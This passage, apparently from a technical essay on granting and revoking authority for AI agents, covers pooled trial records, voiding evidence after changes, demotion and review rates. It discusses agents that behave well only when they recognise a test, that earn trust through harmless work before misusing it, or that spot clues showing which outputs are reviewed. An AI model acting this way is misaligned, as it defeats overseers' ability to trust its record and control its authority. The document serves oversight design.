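A role that exists for an hour can't collect the hundreds of independent results it needs for promotion before its job ends. The harness can solve this by keeping the record with the role's definition, which outlives any one agent. Results from a supplier-query agent created in March and another created in April would then count toward the same total. Larsen and Moghaddam make this possible by attaching trust to a skill, and CHAP does so by collecting evidence for each version of an agent.

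Pooling agents' records makes sense only if the agents are instances of one role. They should match on the details that fix a capability tier, such as the model version and tools, and also on the wording of their instructions. The wording is hard to match when a parent writes new instructions for every child. Two drafts that both call the role a "supplier-query writer" may differ in whether they tell it to admit uncertainty. It helps to use a fixed template with blanks for the month, the folder and the manager's request. The parent can still create a role from scratch, but that role starts with no record.

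Similar inputs matter as much as similar instructions. A hundred successful queries to office suppliers are weak evidence of how a role will handle queries to a building contractor whose invoices depend on stages of work. The harness should also compare the instances' failure rates before it relies on their average. If nine groups of runs never fail and the tenth fails on 10% of its tasks, the pooled failure rate is 1%, assuming each group has the same number of tasks. An operator who sees only that figure could promote the role for the kind of work it does badly.

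A person then decides on promotion between runs, reviewing the template's pooled record perhaps once a week, and the next agent starts with the new grant. This also means that no one has to be available within the hour. During a run, the harness may narrow an agent's authority but never widens it for good behaviour. The method suits recurring roles. A role that a company needs only once stays on trial throughout, which is reasonable because the effort of proving it safe would be wasted.

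### When a change voids the record

An old test result can be genuine and yet irrelevant. Shajari therefore separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. If a company tested an agent on version 17 of its harness, the result is still a true statement about version 17 after an upgrade, but it may not apply to version 18. Evidence *e* can support authority at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

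where *X*ₜ describes the current agent and its surroundings.

After a relevant change, the operator has three options. It can cut the agent back to a sandbox, advice or approved actions until new evidence arrives. It can keep only the parts of the grant whose evidence still applies. Or it can keep the whole grant if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. For the supplier-query role, the second option might work out as follows:

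| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to collect again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model | Tests of the gate and sandbox | Everything about the role's judgement |
| Reworded instructions | Tests of what its tools can reach | Accuracy, tone and willingness to decline |
| An added tool | Drafting quality on the old tasks | Use of the tool, alone and in combination |
| Suppliers start to send scans | The record on typed invoices | Accuracy on scans |

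In the last row, the agent itself does not change. Shajari tested a case like this with a simulated trading agent. Its owner set a ceiling of $30,000 an order, but the evidence supported live orders of only up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been tested, the system removed its live authority and let it propose only practice orders of up to $1,000. The system restored the earlier authority when the market returned to normal. Swapping the agent's model also reduced its authority. Both tests used prepared scenarios in a single field, and neither showed an agent being promoted in stages from a low starting point.

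Evidence can show how uncertain an agent's performance is, but someone still has to choose how much uncertainty to accept, so the same evidence can support different decisions. In another test, two owners had identical evidence after the market changed. One owner's cautious policy limited the agent to practice orders of up to $1,000, while the other's more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

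The problem is harder when agents can revise their own instructions. Larsen and Moghaddam let agents revise a skill's playbook (its working instructions) based on past results, but not its trust level, so a skill with full autonomy keeps that level after its instructions change. It would be safer to lower the skill's level after each significant revision. To make this less tedious, the harness could save the inputs from earlier trials and replay them with the new version. Replaying 300 drafts may take only minutes because nobody sends them, but it won't show how the new version handles a supplier's reply.

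Until somebody notices a change, such as a model that its provider has altered without renaming, the old authority stays in force.

### Demotion

Operators often have to demote an agent before anyone knows what went wrong, but they can wait for evidence before promoting one. Shajari therefore suggests that demotion may be faster than promotion, with a waiting period to stop an agent from moving back and forth between levels.

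Sharma and colleagues start each tool's score at 100 and lower it for each type of problem. In their example, a faulty update makes a tool recommend settings outside the approved range. The tool loses 18 points for this, 10 more for the resulting drop in network performance, and 3 for a further anomaly. Its score is then 69, just below the limit of 70, so it moves from trusted to monitored. A monitored tool can still change the network, and by default it has to stay monitored for 24 hours before the software can restrict it. Revoking it takes at least another four hours.

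These delays prevent a brief fault during maintenance from shutting down a useful tool. But they apply however far the score falls, so a trusted tool that drops suddenly from 80 to 20 still moves only to the monitored state. A new tool is easier to stop, because a critical violation in the learning state leads directly to revocation. Among payment tools, the trusted ones should be easier to stop, since they usually have more authority that can be misused. Sharma and colleagues evaluated their design in simulation and treat the exact values as illustrative, so an operator could add an immediate suspension for severe events and keep the delays for minor ones.

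Demotion also depends on how quickly anyone notices that a role has got worse. If a reviewer checks a fraction *s* of the output and the role now fails at rate *p*, the first detected failure comes after an average of

1 / (*p* · *s*)

outputs. With a 5% failure rate, a clerk who reads every query will find a bad one after about 20. A clerk who reads one in ten will find it after about 200, and by then the role may have sent nine other bad ones. Reducing review is itself a grant of authority for this reason, even if the role's tools stay the same.

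The new level has to apply to work already under way. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and records that number on every approval. If an agent queues an order under version 41 and a demotion then creates version 42, the software that executes the order should reject it and require a new decision. In a test, a local gateway stopped such an order before it reached a simulated broker. The check can't recall an order that an outside service has already accepted.

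People also need a way to take the work back. Larsen and Moghaddam would reset the skill to shadow, restore the previous instructions and return staff to their old tools the same day. They want companies to rehearse this before extending the system to a second department. They also propose measuring success mainly by how quickly a skill reaches full autonomy, checked against how often it gets worse or needs a rollback. Measuring speed gives managers a reason to promote skills early, so a company should give at least as much attention to the other two measures.

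### Why a good record may mislead

The tasks in a trial may be easier than the job. Suppose 5% of invoices involve a complication such as a changed bank account, and the role mishandles a fifth of those but no others. Its overall failure rate is only 1%. A random sample of 300 invoices would contain about 15 complicated ones, and even a perfect record on 15 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% on that group. The remedy is to test the difficult cases separately and include many more of them than would turn up in ordinary work. Whoever is responsible for the ceiling should choose them, and the parent agent shouldn't see them beforehand.

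A longer trial doesn't help if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because even 3,000 clean results would then measure only its behaviour in tests. Shajari acknowledges that authentic, up-to-date evidence may still overstate how well an agent behaves in operation, and that the system's formal rules don't account for this. The concern is practical, since Claude often recognized Anthropic's simulated tests as at least partly fake.

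Shadow work on real inputs reduces the difference between trial and operation because the tasks are the same. Random checks after promotion help more. If the clerk reads an unpredictable tenth of the supplier queries, and the harness reports "queued" to the role after every draft, the role has no obvious way to tell which queries a person will see. A capable model might still find a clue, such as a delay before some messages go out. These steps weaken the objection but don't settle it, and no source here measures how much they help.

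Rare but severe failures are beyond the reach of any practical trial. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 payments would take about 30,000 clean ones. The operator can instead limit the size of each loss. After *n* clean and independent payments, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so with a payment limit of *M* the average loss per payment is probably below

3*M* / *n*.

If the company can accept an average loss of $10 a payment, a $50 payment limit requires 15 clean payments and a $2,000 limit requires 600. The operator therefore has a reason to raise the limit gradually. This calculation doesn't cover an attack that corrupts many payments together, so the role also needs a limit on its daily total.

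The most serious objection is that an agent can gain trust through harmless work and then use it to do something dangerous, as the 79 balance lookups would allow under AgentCap. Separate levels for separate skills prevent the simplest version of this. Good drafts of supplier queries would then count towards permission to send queries, but not to make payments. Shajari similarly distinguishes skill at analysis from fitness to trade alone, and adds that success with practice trades is little evidence of how an agent would handle delays, partial orders or irreversible losses in a live market. Each new power therefore needs its own trial, starting with small and preferably reversible actions.

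Even within one skill, an agent can behave well until the stakes are high enough. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts that an agent may be able to manufacture the evidence that earns it more authority. It therefore uses evidence only to judge whether the agent is likely to misuse its authority, and relies on a fixed ceiling to limit the damage if that judgement is wrong. Making authority expire unless the agent keeps earning it reduces how much the agent holds at any one time, but not the most it could ever obtain, because it can repeat the behaviour that earned the authority before. So before approving the first promotion of the supplier-query role, the company should ask whether it could tolerate the damage if the role reached its ceiling and then turned out to be untrustworthy. If it couldn't, the ceiling is too high, however good the role's trial record is.
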